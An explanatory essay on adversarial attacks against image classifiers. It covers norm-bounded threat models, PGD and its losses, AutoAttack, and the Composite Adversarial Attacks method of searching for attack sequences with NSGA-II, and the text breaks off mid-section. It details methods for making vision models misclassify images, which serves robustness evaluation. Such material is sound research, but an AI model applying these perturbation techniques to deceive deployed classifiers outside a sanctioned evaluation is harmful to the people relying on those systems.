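# Searching over sequences and combinations of adversarial attacks

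## Adversarial attacks, their limits, and the ways to combine them

An adversarial attack is a procedure that changes an input to a machine-learning model, usually only slightly, so that the model makes a mistake. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An attack might change a photograph's pixel values too slightly for a viewer to notice, so that the model's label switches from "cat" to "truck".

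Researchers have published dozens of adversarial attacks, and none is the strongest against every model, so people who test models have long combined several by hand. Since about 2020, a few groups have used search programs to choose the combinations. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) searches for a chain of attacks in which each one starts from the output of the one before. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, which picks a group of attacks to run side by side. Other researchers chain changes of colour, brightness and angle with pixel noise. Whether any of these combinations is stronger than the best single attack in it depends largely on what the attacker is allowed to do.

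### What the attacker may do

Without rules, an attacker could trivially succeed by swapping the photograph of the cat for one of a truck. An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual rule on capabilities, which is that a misclassified input $x'$ counts as an adversarial example for the original $x$ only if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the distance between the two inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small number. The perturbation set is all the versions of $x$ that obey this rule, whether or not they are misclassified.

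For images, $D$ is usually a norm of the difference between the two pictures. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, which researchers divide by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Under the common limit of 8/255, an attack may change every value in the picture at once by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

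The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total and leaves the attacker free to decide where to spend it. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values each, the usual l2 limit is 0.5. An attacker could spend all of that on one value, moving it by about 127 levels, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two. Neither limit contains the other. A picture in which every value has moved by eight levels has an l2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit, while the picture with one wildly altered value breaks the l-infinity limit. (On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the customary limits are 4/255 and 3.)

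Norm-bounded threat models limit the size of a perturbation, a constraint nobody expects real attackers to follow. Carlini and colleagues call these threat models highly limited but defend them because they are precise enough to support careful work and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Tests of defenses normally assume a white-box attacker, following the old security principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

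Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attack, and it classifies 87.14% of clean test images correctly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reduced the network's robust accuracy to 44.04%, which works out to an attack success rate of 49.5%.

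### Projected gradient descent and its losses

The most popular white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). A model's loss $L$ is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the loss small; PGD leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to make the loss large. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

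The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss for the true label $y$. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back into the perturbation set $x+S$. With an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the projection clips each value, so one that is eleven levels from the original goes back to eight. Each step takes one gradient evaluation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the network, and researchers usually measure an attack's compute in gradient evaluations. A single step of size $\epsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a quick attack that its inventors did not intend as a serious test.

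PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss near its starting point, which might be a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, and the group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, though isolated higher ones might exist. The conjecture has roughly held up. The recorded robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network was 47.04% before Croce and Hein lowered it to 44.04%, so about three images in a hundred had adversarial examples that earlier attacks missed.

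On other models the miss is far larger, and the reason is often the choice of loss. The standard one is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, written $z$, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. As Croce and Hein work out, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

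$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the model assigns a probability $p_y$ close to 1 to the true class, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and so is the gradient. PGD can still use a tiny gradient because it uses only the sign. But if the true class's logit exceeds the others by a few hundred, the gradient is rounded to exactly zero and PGD has no direction to step in. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it doesn't change the network's decisions.

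Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. Without that rescaling, Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, run on cross-entropy, lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67% under attack. The same algorithm with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%.

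The alternatives are margin losses. The simplest, due to Carlini and Wagner, is $\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$, the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, whereas no single cross-entropy value separates correct from incorrect predictions. It still scales with the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

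### Why a failed attack proves little

Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack can miss one that exists. The image is then wrongly counted as robust, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Carlini and colleagues use the term gradient masking for defenses that degrade the gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

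Published defenses have often overstated their robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated working attacks on seven of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote guidelines a year later to prevent such mistakes, but *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) counts 13 defenses published after the guidelines that again overstated their robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a sensible check, which is to alter the defense so that adversarial examples certainly exist and then run the same attack again. If the attack still finds none, its failure against the original defense is not evidence of robustness.

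Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks with no settings to tune. It consists of their improved PGD with cross-entropy; the same algorithm with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary; and Square Attack, a black-box method that uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points. It remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The robust accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on the true value. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis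 and colleagues (2026) assembled larger groups of other attacks and, on 13 held-out models, got l2 robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack's. On l-infinity, the norm most defenses and attacks have targeted, AutoAttack was still the stronger attack by 0.2 points.

### Three ways to use two attacks

Suppose a tester has two attacks, A and B. The tester can try both on some images and keep whichever does better overall. The tester can also run both separately on every image and count a success if either one works, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. This is called an attack ensemble. The third option is to run the attacks in sequence, starting B from the image that A produced. Mao and colleagues call such a sequence an attack policy, and argue that A may move the image close to the decision boundary, which makes it easier for B to succeed.

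The invented results below show how these options can give different outcomes for six images that the model initially classifies correctly. "Yes" means that the model ends up misclassifying the image.

| Image | A alone | B alone | Ensemble of A and B | A then B, final picture only | A then B, A's picture also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
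| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Successes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The ensemble column has a "yes" wherever A or B has one, so it can never fall below either. Liu and colleagues show this formally by scoring each attack 1 or 0 on an image and taking the maximum as the ensemble's score, which adding a member can never lower. They fix the random seeds so that an attack gives the same result each time. The ensemble gains nothing if A and B break the same images, and Carlini and colleagues remark that in practice the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the combined figure. In Croce and Hein's results for one well-known CIFAR-10 defense, the best member of AutoAttack lowers accuracy to 59.54% and all four together lower it to 59.53%. For another defense, the best member lowers it to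 20.44% and the ensemble to 18.50%. The ensemble also runs every member, so a fair comparison would give the best single attack the same number of gradient evaluations as the whole ensemble.

A sequence has no such protection. In the table, its final pictures fool the model twice, while those from A alone fool it three times. With cross-entropy, B can undo A's success even when it raises the loss as intended. Suppose the model gives A's picture a probability of 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for one wrong class. The model is wrong, and the loss is 0.80. B then finds a picture with 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of two wrong classes. The loss rises to 0.92, but the model is now right.

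The remedy is to keep A's output and count it too. Mao and colleagues collect all the intermediate results of a policy and treat them as an ensemble, so their reported scores are for both a sequence and an ensemble. Keeping the intermediate pictures guarantees that the sequence does no worse than A, but it can still do worse than B, as image 4 shows, because the sequence never runs B on the original picture. To cover that case, the tester must also run B on the original picture.

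On image 5, A and B each fail alone, so an ensemble of the two also fails, but B succeeds when it starts from A's output. Images like this are the reason to use sequences. Mao and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar example, in which A is a spatial attack that rotates and shifts the picture and B is FGSM. Running B after A gives an error rate 26% higher than the ensemble of the two.

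But this can happen in two ways. If A and B both work within the same limit of 8/255, and the chain as a whole must also respect that limit, then the picture that broke the model was already in B's perturbation set. B failed to find it from the original starting point but found it from a better one. In the rotation example, the successful picture is rotated and has pixel noise. FGSM alone cannot rotate the picture and the spatial attack alone cannot add noise, so neither could have produced it. The 26% could come from a better starting point, from the extra pictures that only the combination can produce, or from both.

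A model has one true robust accuracy for a given test set and perturbation set. Better search brings the measured accuracy down towards that value, while a larger perturbation set lowers the value itself. The true value is usually unknown, but a proof sometimes gives a lower bound. For example, one of the models that Croce and Hein tested, a classifier of handwritten digits, is proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% within an l-infinity limit of 0.3. AutoAttack brought its measured accuracy down to 93.96%, so even a perfect search could lower it by at most another 0.64 points. If a combination of attacks lowered it to 80%, some of the images it used would have to be outside the perturbation set.

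Such a result could still be worth having, since Carlini and colleagues regard attacks outside a defense's stated threat model as useful research. They don't count these attacks as breaking the defense, because its designers never claimed it would withstand them. So when a combination beats its strongest component, we need to know whether it searched the same perturbation set better or searched a larger one.

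## How a sequence of attacks is written down and kept within a limit

Mao and colleagues call their method Composite Adversarial Attack (CAA). It treats every attack as an operation, meaning a function that takes a picture and returns a changed picture of the same size. An attack policy is then several of these functions, one inside another:

$$s(x) = A_N(\ldots A_2(A_1(x;\ \epsilon_1, t_1);\ \epsilon_2, t_2)\ldots;\ \epsilon_N, t_N)$$

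The formula reads from the inside out. $A_1$ changes the original picture $x$, $A_2$ changes the result, and so on up to $A_N$. The full version also lists the model as an input to every operation. Each operation has a budget of two numbers. The magnitude $\epsilon$ is the largest change it may make to the picture it receives, and $t$ is the number of steps it may take.

CAA searches over the operations, their order, and the magnitude and number of steps in each operation's budget. Magnitude and number of steps each take one of eight equally spaced values. In the policies published for a limit of 8/255, the magnitudes are whole multiples of 1/255, and the step counts for PGD and its close relatives are multiples of 25, up to 200. CAA doesn't search over the step size because it uses Croce and Hein's rule to adjust it during the run.

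### The pool of operations

Mao and colleagues use a pool of 32 operations: six l-infinity attacks, six l2 attacks, 19 unrestricted attacks and an identity operation that returns the image unchanged. Each policy draws from only one of the three attack groups, plus the identity operation.

| Group | Operations | What the search chooses |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, PGD with a margin loss, MultiTargeted, SPSA | operations, order, magnitudes, steps |
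| l2 | PGD, PGD with momentum, MultiTargeted, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, DDN, Square Attack | operations, order, magnitudes, steps |
| Unrestricted | 17 image corruptions, rotation with shifting, SPSA | operations and order only |

Momentum means that each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at once in random directions and comparing the model's outputs. It appears in two of the groups, so the total of 32 counts it twice. DDN looks for a small l2 change by shrinking the perturbation whenever it fools the model and enlarging it whenever it doesn't. The corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, have a fixed, mild strength. The rotation attack tries 125 combinations of angle and shift, up to 30 degrees and five pixels, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

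The identity operation lets a policy with a fixed number of places represent a shorter one. For example, MultiTargeted followed by two identity operations is the same as MultiTargeted alone. A search over policies of length three therefore also covers every pair of attacks and every single attack. CAA sometimes returns one of these shorter policies. When Mao and colleagues searched for a policy to run on one network, VGG16, so that the resulting pictures would fool another, ResNet50, the search returned FGSM, identity and PGD with momentum, which is a chain of two attacks.

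For l-infinity policies, each place has seven possible operations, eight magnitudes and eight step counts, so there are 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 choices. With three places, that gives

$$(8 \times 8 \times 7)^3 = 89{,}915{,}392$$

or about 90 million policies. Many of them are duplicates, since the identity operation has no settings, FGSM always takes one step, and it makes no difference where in the chain the identity operation sits. Without the duplicates, about 35 million remain. The unrestricted group has 20 operations, including the identity, and no settings to search, so it gives only 20³ = 8,000 policies of length three. Mao and colleagues speak of "thousands of possible policies", which fits the unrestricted group but is far too low for the other two.

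Testing every policy is impractical for the norm-bounded groups. The CIFAR-10 search scores policies on 4,000 images, so a policy that takes 800 gradient evaluations per image would need 3.2 million for a single score. Mao and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that tests only a tiny fraction of the policies.

### Keeping the total change within the limit

Each magnitude limits the change that an operation makes to its own input, so the changes in a chain can add up. Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and the policy has two attacks, each with a magnitude of 8/255. The first attack raises the value to 128 and the second raises it to 136, so the total change is 16/255 and the picture is outside the perturbation set.

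Mao and colleagues prevent this with re-projection, which brings the accumulated change back within an overall limit. Here it clips 136 back to 128. For l2 policies, re-projection rescales the whole change instead. If two attacks each make a change of l2 size 0.5 in the same direction, the total is 1.0 and re-projection halves it. If the changes are at right angles, the total is about 0.71, and re-projection multiplies it by about 0.71 to get back to 0.5.

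In Mao and colleagues' diagram, re-projection applies when the sum of the magnitudes so far exceeds the overall limit. This test catches every total change that exceeds the limit, because the norm of a total change is never larger than the sum of the norms of its parts. It can also trigger when there is nothing to clip. If the second attack had lowered the value from 128 to 121, the total change would be one level, even though the magnitudes would still add up to 16/255.

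Clipping also narrows the range of values the second attack can reach. As written, the formula allows the attack to move a value of 128 anywhere from 120 to 136, but clipping reduces that range to 120 to 128. The attack can't reach values from 112 to 119 from this starting point, although they are within the overall limit and it could reach them from the original picture.

Mao and colleagues describe re-projection as a step between consecutive attacks, but the final image must also stay within the limit. Their released evaluation script, *test_attacker.py*, passes the overall limit to every attack, including the last. As long as each attack enforces it, a norm-bounded policy has the same perturbation set as a single attack with the same limit, so a policy that beats its strongest component must have searched that set better. The unrestricted policies have no overall norm limit, so beating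 their strongest component doesn't necessarily mean they searched better.

### Does an earlier attack give a better start?

Mao and colleagues claim that earlier attacks help later ones by bringing the picture closer to the decision boundary, and they support this with a citation and an example.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studies black-box attackers who need to limit their queries to the target model. The method creates candidate adversarial examples on the attacker's own models and uses them as starting points for an attack that queries the target. This reduced the number of queries and raised the success rate on three image datasets. The result is good evidence that these starting points save queries, but an attacker who can compute a few hundred exact gradients needs them much less.

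The example chain is the rotation attack followed by FGSM. The model classifies 90% of the clean pictures correctly, and the best single attack lowers this to 65%. An ensemble of the two attacks lowers it to 56%, and the chain lowers it to 30%. The 26% improvement that Mao and colleagues report is the difference between the ensemble and the chain in percentage points. But the chain also has a larger perturbation set than either attack alone, so these figures can't show how much the starting point helped.

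Experiments that stay within one norm limit are more informative. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) modified Croce and Hein's version of PGD to use one loss for a short initialization and another for the main run. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy throughout and 68.23% with the DLR loss throughout. Starting with cross-entropy and switching to DLR gave 67.67% in about the same running time. This combination beat DLR alone on all 12 models they tested.

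They also tried the reverse order, which gave 69.55% on the same network, and they conclude that cross-entropy is the better loss to start with. But their results make explanations based on which loss comes first doubtful, because starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy beat cross-entropy alone on all eight models where they tried it. The benefit may come from switching losses, in either order.

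Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) found something similar in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Switching between losses during a single 100-step PGD run gave a stronger attack than PGD with any one of the losses on all 25 l-infinity models they tested. Their analysis suggests that switching takes the search through more distant intermediate points, which would help even if the first loss did not bring the image any closer to the decision boundary.

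Changing the loss could also help because PGD stalls at a local maximum of its own loss. A second attack with the same loss could increase that loss only slightly, but the same image is usually not a maximum of a different loss. This fits a remark by Mao and colleagues that pairing PGD with its momentum version adds little, since the two share the same principle and loss. CAA's PGD operation also uses a random start, so it doesn't begin exactly where the previous attack stopped.

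### What the best policy costs

The best l-infinity policy that CAA found by attacking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has three operations, each with the full magnitude of 8/255:

1. MultiTargeted, 50 steps
2. MultiTargeted, 25 steps
3. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, 125 steps

MultiTargeted, which comes from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), fixes a wrong class $i$ and runs PGD on the difference $z_i - z_y$, then does the same for the next wrong class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there are nine wrong ones, and each "step" of MultiTargeted takes nine gradient evaluations. The whole policy costs

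$$50 \times 9 + 25 \times 9 + 125 = 450 + 225 + 125 = 800$$

gradient evaluations per picture, which is the figure that Mao and colleagues list. Their best single attack is MultiTargeted with 100 steps, and they list it at 900, so they evidently charge for all nine targets there too.

As printed, the compute term in their search objective instead adds up the steps, which gives 200 for this policy. If the search used that formula literally, it counted only a ninth of MultiTargeted's computation, which would have favoured policies that rely on that attack. Step counts are also hard to compare between papers. Antoniou and colleagues describe MultiTargeted as dividing a fixed number of iterations among its targets, so 50 steps in their sense would leave only five or six per target.

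A longer policy does not necessarily require more gradient evaluations. The best policy of length two runs MultiTargeted for 50 steps and margin-loss PGD for 100, which takes 550 gradient evaluations. The best policy of length five takes only 801, because its last two operations are a 25-step PGD and a single step of FGSM. The best l2 policy has three operations but takes 2,025 by the same count, with 100 steps of MultiTargeted, 125 of PGD and 1,000 of DDN.

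By Mao and colleagues' own description, MultiTargeted uses margin losses, so no operation in the l-infinity policy uses cross-entropy. Yet they explain the third operation by saying that its margin loss complements attacks based on cross-entropy. The two attacks differ in that MultiTargeted keeps to one wrong class per run, while the third operation can switch between them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* had already combined the same two losses by hand, with a separate run for each wrong class and one more for the ordinary margin loss. Each of those runs starts from a point sampled from the perturbation set, whereas CAA starts each attack from the previous one's output.

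### Part sequence, part ensemble

The 800 gradient evaluations cover one run of the chain. The reported attack also counts the intermediate images, which makes it part sequence and part ensemble but requires no additional evaluations.

The size of the ensemble differs between the paper and the code. In the 2021 conference version, Mao and colleagues say that the identity operation can skip any attack in the sequence and that they combine the results of all the shorter policies this produces. A chain of three operations contains seven such policies, counting the full chain. *test_attacker.py* runs five of them, because after the first attack it runs each later attack twice, once on the original image and once on the output of the chain so far.

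The table shows how much computation each version takes for the best l-infinity policy, with the operations numbered as above. "1→2" means that operation 2 starts from the output of operation 1.

| Version | Sequences that can score a success | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Final picture only | 1→2→3 | 800 |
| Final and intermediate pictures | 1, 1→2, 1→2→3 | 800 |
| Released script | 1, 2, 3, 1→2, 1→2→3 | 1,150 |
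| All shorter policies as well | 1, 2, 3, 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 1→2→3 | 1,400 |

The script may not match the published experiments. Its l2 policy gives PGD 25 steps, while the paper gives it 125, and the l2 code may contain bugs, according to the code's README, *This is the Pytorch implementation of the AAAI2021 paper Composite Adversarial Attacks*. If the published l-infinity results came from this procedure, the attack used 1,150 gradient evaluations, more than the 900 listed for the best single attack and the 1,000 listed for PGD with ten restarts, but less than a quarter of the 4,850 listed for AutoAttack.

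The script also runs operations 2 and 3 on the original picture, so it contains an ordinary ensemble of all three operations. That ensemble could beat the best single operation without chaining. To measure what chaining adds, a tester would have to count the pictures that only 1→2 or 1→2→3 breaks.

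## Evolutionary and multi-objective search for an attack sequence

A genetic algorithm keeps a small collection of candidate solutions, called a population, and repeatedly makes new candidates by recombining and altering the better ones. Mao and colleagues use a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II to search for attack policies. NSGA-II suits this search because it needs only a score for each policy, and replacing FGSM with PGD in a chain is a discrete change that has no gradient.

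*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II for problems with several conflicting objectives. In the search for an attack policy, the attacker wants to minimize both robust accuracy and computation. A policy that takes more steps usually fools the model on more images, so one policy is rarely best on both objectives.

### How NSGA-II ranks policies

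The table gives invented results for five policies.

| Policy | Robust accuracy | Gradient evaluations per picture | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.0% | 100 | 1 |
| B | 51.0% | 300 | 1 |
| C | 50.5% | 500 | 1 |
| D | 49.0% | 800 | 1 |
| E | 52.0% | 600 | 2 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. B dominates E because it leaves the model with lower accuracy and needs half as much computation. Neither B nor D dominates the other, since D is stronger but needs more computation than B.

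NSGA-II sorts the population by this rule. The first front contains the policies that no other policy in the population dominates, here A, B, C and D. The algorithm then sets those aside and applies the same rule to the rest to get the second front, and so on. Ideally, the search would find the Pareto front, the set of policies that no policy in the entire search space dominates.

Within a front, NSGA-II prefers policies that have few close neighbours, so that the population doesn't bunch up around one trade-off. It measures this with the crowding distance. For each objective, it takes the gap between the policy's two neighbours and divides it by the full range, then adds up the results. For B, whose neighbours are A and C, this gives

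$$\frac{54.0 - 50.5}{54.0 - 49.0} + \frac{500 - 100}{800 - 100} \approx 1.27$$

C's distance is about 1.11. A and D are at the ends of the front, so NSGA-II gives them an infinite distance and drops them last. If it could keep only three of these four policies, it would drop C.

### The search step by step

With the settings that Mao and colleagues use for l-infinity policies, the search goes as follows:

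1. **Start.** The algorithm creates 20 random policies by drawing an operation, a magnitude and a number of steps for every place.
2. **Evaluation.** It runs each policy on 4,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and scores the result.
3. **Selection.** It draws two policies at random and keeps the one in the better front. If both are in the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins. Repeating these small tournaments gives the parents.
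4. **Crossover.** Two parents swap parts. For example, the first operation of "MultiTargeted, PGD, FGSM" might join the last two of "PGD, margin-loss PGD, identity" to give "MultiTargeted, margin-loss PGD, identity".
5. **Mutation.** A random change replaces an operation or alters its budget, for instance from 125 steps to 150.
6. **Survival.** The algorithm evaluates the ten new policies, adds them to the 20 old ones, sorts all 30 and keeps the best 20.

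Steps 3 to 6 make up one generation, and the search runs for 40 generations. Deb and colleagues' original version creates as many offspring as parents, but the survival step is the same. Because old policies compete with new ones, a good policy stays in the population until better ones replace it.

The search evaluates 20 + 40 × 10 = 420 policies, or 410 if the starting population counts as the first generation. That is about one in 80,000 of the 35 million distinct l-infinity policies of length three. If the average policy takes 800 gradient evaluations per picture, the whole search takes about 1.3 billion. Mao and colleagues list AutoAttack at 4,850 per picture, which comes to 48.5 million for the entire CIFAR-10 test set. So when they describe CAA as six times faster than AutoAttack, they are counting only the computation needed to run a policy that the search has already found.

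### One score or a trade-off curve?

Mao and colleagues combine the two objectives into one number, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_x \left[F(s(x)) \ne y\right] + \alpha \sum_{i} t_i$$

The bracket is 1 if the policy $s$ makes the model $F$ misclassify the picture $x$ and 0 otherwise. The second sum adds up the steps of all the operations, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of each step relative to a misclassification. For l-infinity policies, $\alpha$ is "10e-4", which read literally is 0.001. For l2 policies, which may take up to 2,000 steps per operation, $\alpha$ is a hundred times smaller.

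It's hard to tell how much the cost term matters. As written, the first term counts pictures, so one more broken picture out of 4,000 offsets 1,000 extra steps. A policy of three gradient attacks has at most 600 steps, so the cost term could only break ties. The search would then have put almost no pressure on attack length, yet the policy it returned has attacks of 50, 25 and 125 steps when each could have had 200. The search may never have tried the longer versions, or they may have been no stronger.

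If the first term were the fraction of broken pictures instead, 200 steps would cost as much as 20 percentage points of robust accuracy. A search on that basis should have returned something much shorter. MultiTargeted alone with 100 steps gives up less than one point and would save ten. (Some people write 10e-4 when they mean 0.0001, and that value would put the two policies almost level.)

The formula is also an odd fit with NSGA-II. When policies are compared on a single score, the one with the better score always dominates, so each distinct score forms its own front and crowding distance has almost no effect. NSGA-II then becomes an ordinary genetic algorithm that keeps the 20 best policies. Mao and colleagues say they use the formula to evaluate policies during the search. But they also plot the trade-off curves that the search found, and Liu and colleagues describe CAA as treating success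 and steps as separate objectives. Perhaps the search used both objectives, and the formula was used only to choose the final policy. The README of the released code, *This is the Pytorch implementation of the AAAI2021 paper Composite Adversarial Attacks*, explains how to run a policy but not how to search for one, so it doesn't resolve the question.

A weighted sum can miss useful policies. Srinivas and Deb (1994), who developed the predecessor of NSGA-II, warned that the solution depends largely on the chosen weights. Some good solutions don't win under any weights. In the table of invented results, suppose the weighted sum subtracts $w$ percentage points from a policy's score for each gradient evaluation. C beats B only if $w$ is below 0.0025, and it beats D only if $w$ is above 0.005, so C can never come first. Yet C is the strongest policy for a tester limited to 500 gradient evaluations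 per picture, and a search that returns the whole front would include it.

Liu and colleagues object that CAA's users must set the weight by hand and that the best value is hard to determine. This is a fair criticism of the single score, but it applies less to a trade-off curve, because a tester who knows their budget can pick the strongest policy within it without choosing a weight.

They also object that users must choose the policy length. The identity operation reduces this problem, since a search over five places also covers every shorter policy. But searching five places raises the number of l-infinity combinations from 90 million to about 18 trillion, so a few hundred evaluations cover even less of the space. AutoAE, Liu and colleagues' greedy alternative, determines the number of attacks automatically and generally needs about half of CAA's GPU hours, although users must still cap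 the total number of steps.

### Is NSGA-II better than other search methods?

Mao and colleagues compared four ways of searching for a policy, presumably on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, since the robust accuracy for NSGA-II is the same as their main result for that network.

| Search method | Robust accuracy under the policy found | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 100 policies | 52.09% | 8 hours |
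| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

In the reinforcement learning version, a small recurrent network generates policies and learns from their scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a model, here a random forest, to the scores of policies already tested and uses its predictions to choose what to test next. Mao and colleagues found that both methods took longer than NSGA-II and tended to get stuck in local optima. They suggest that NSGA-II is faster because it has no model to train.

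The search budgets were unequal, with random search trying 100 policies and NSGA-II about 420. If random search had continued at the same rate for three days, it would have tried 900. Mao and colleagues don't say how many policies the other two methods evaluated. They also report only one result per method, without indicating how much it would vary across repeated searches.

The weaker methods also did surprisingly poorly. The best single attack, MultiTargeted with 100 steps, lowers this network's accuracy to 50.12%. Although that attack is in the search space, reinforcement learning used five GPU-days and found a weaker one, and Bayesian optimisation beat MultiTargeted by only 0.1 points.

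Even random search should have done better. With seven operations and eight magnitudes, each position in the chain has a 1 in 56 chance of being MultiTargeted at full magnitude, so about five in 100 random policies should contain it. Some of those would run it late in the chain or with only 25 steps, but it's still odd that none got below 52%. I expect a well-tuned random search would come much closer to NSGA-II.

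### Do policies carry over to other models?

Three GPU-days per model would be a lot of compute for a robustness test, so it matters whether a policy found on one model works on others. Mao and colleagues took the policy found on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and ran it unchanged on three other architectures and on networks trained on three other datasets. The attack still used each new model's gradients, so only the policy was transferred. They then repeated the search on each model.

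| Target | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | How much lower with the ResNet-50 policy | How much lower still after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41% | 0.19 points | 0.09 points |
| DenseNet | 50.27% | 0.37 points | no change |
| Inception | 48.12% | 0.45 points | 0.06 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.36% | 0.45 points | 0.17 points |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 88.61% | 0.29 points | 0.08 points |
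| CIFAR-100 | 17.84% | 0.25 points | 0.05 points |

The borrowed policy gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all six defenses, by a third of a point on average. Searching again lowered it by less than another tenth of a point. A new search also helped little on six other published CIFAR-10 defenses, lowering robust accuracy by between zero and 0.19 points. Mao and colleagues caution that a policy is not guaranteed to transfer from one defense to another. Gradient attacks also work reasonably well on all of these defenses, and a defense that masks its gradients might need a very different policy.

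The policies help explain why searching again adds so little. All six new searches returned a policy that starts with MultiTargeted and uses it twice. The search on DenseNet returned the same policy as the one on ResNet-50, including the step counts. Each search tries only about 420 of 35 million policies, so this match would be a remarkable coincidence unless the second search started from the result of the first. Mao and colleagues don't say whether it did.

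Changing the score changes the policy much more. Mao and colleagues' black-box experiments scored a policy by how well its adversarial images fooled a second network, and MultiTargeted no longer appeared in any of the six resulting policies. All six began with FGSM at a magnitude of 2/255 or 3/255 and then used PGD with momentum. Their advantage over an ensemble was at most 0.6 points, and in one of the six cases the ensemble was slightly stronger.

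### Optimising several losses at once

Multi-objective methods can also work inside a single attack. In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat different loss functions as objectives and try to increase them all on the same image. They use eight losses, including cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, and four found by automated search in earlier work.

These losses are all proxies for the same goal, making the model misclassify the image, so an attacker doesn't need to know how much cross-entropy could be exchanged for a higher margin. A trade-off curve is more useful for success and computation, because an attacker who wants a policy that takes less computation may have to accept a weaker one. The method also doesn't search for a sequence or try to reduce computation, since the user fixes the number of steps in advance.

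MOS-Attack works on a set of $K$ perturbations $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_K$ of the same picture. For each loss $f_i$, it takes the highest value that any perturbation reaches, and then it tries to raise the lowest of these values:

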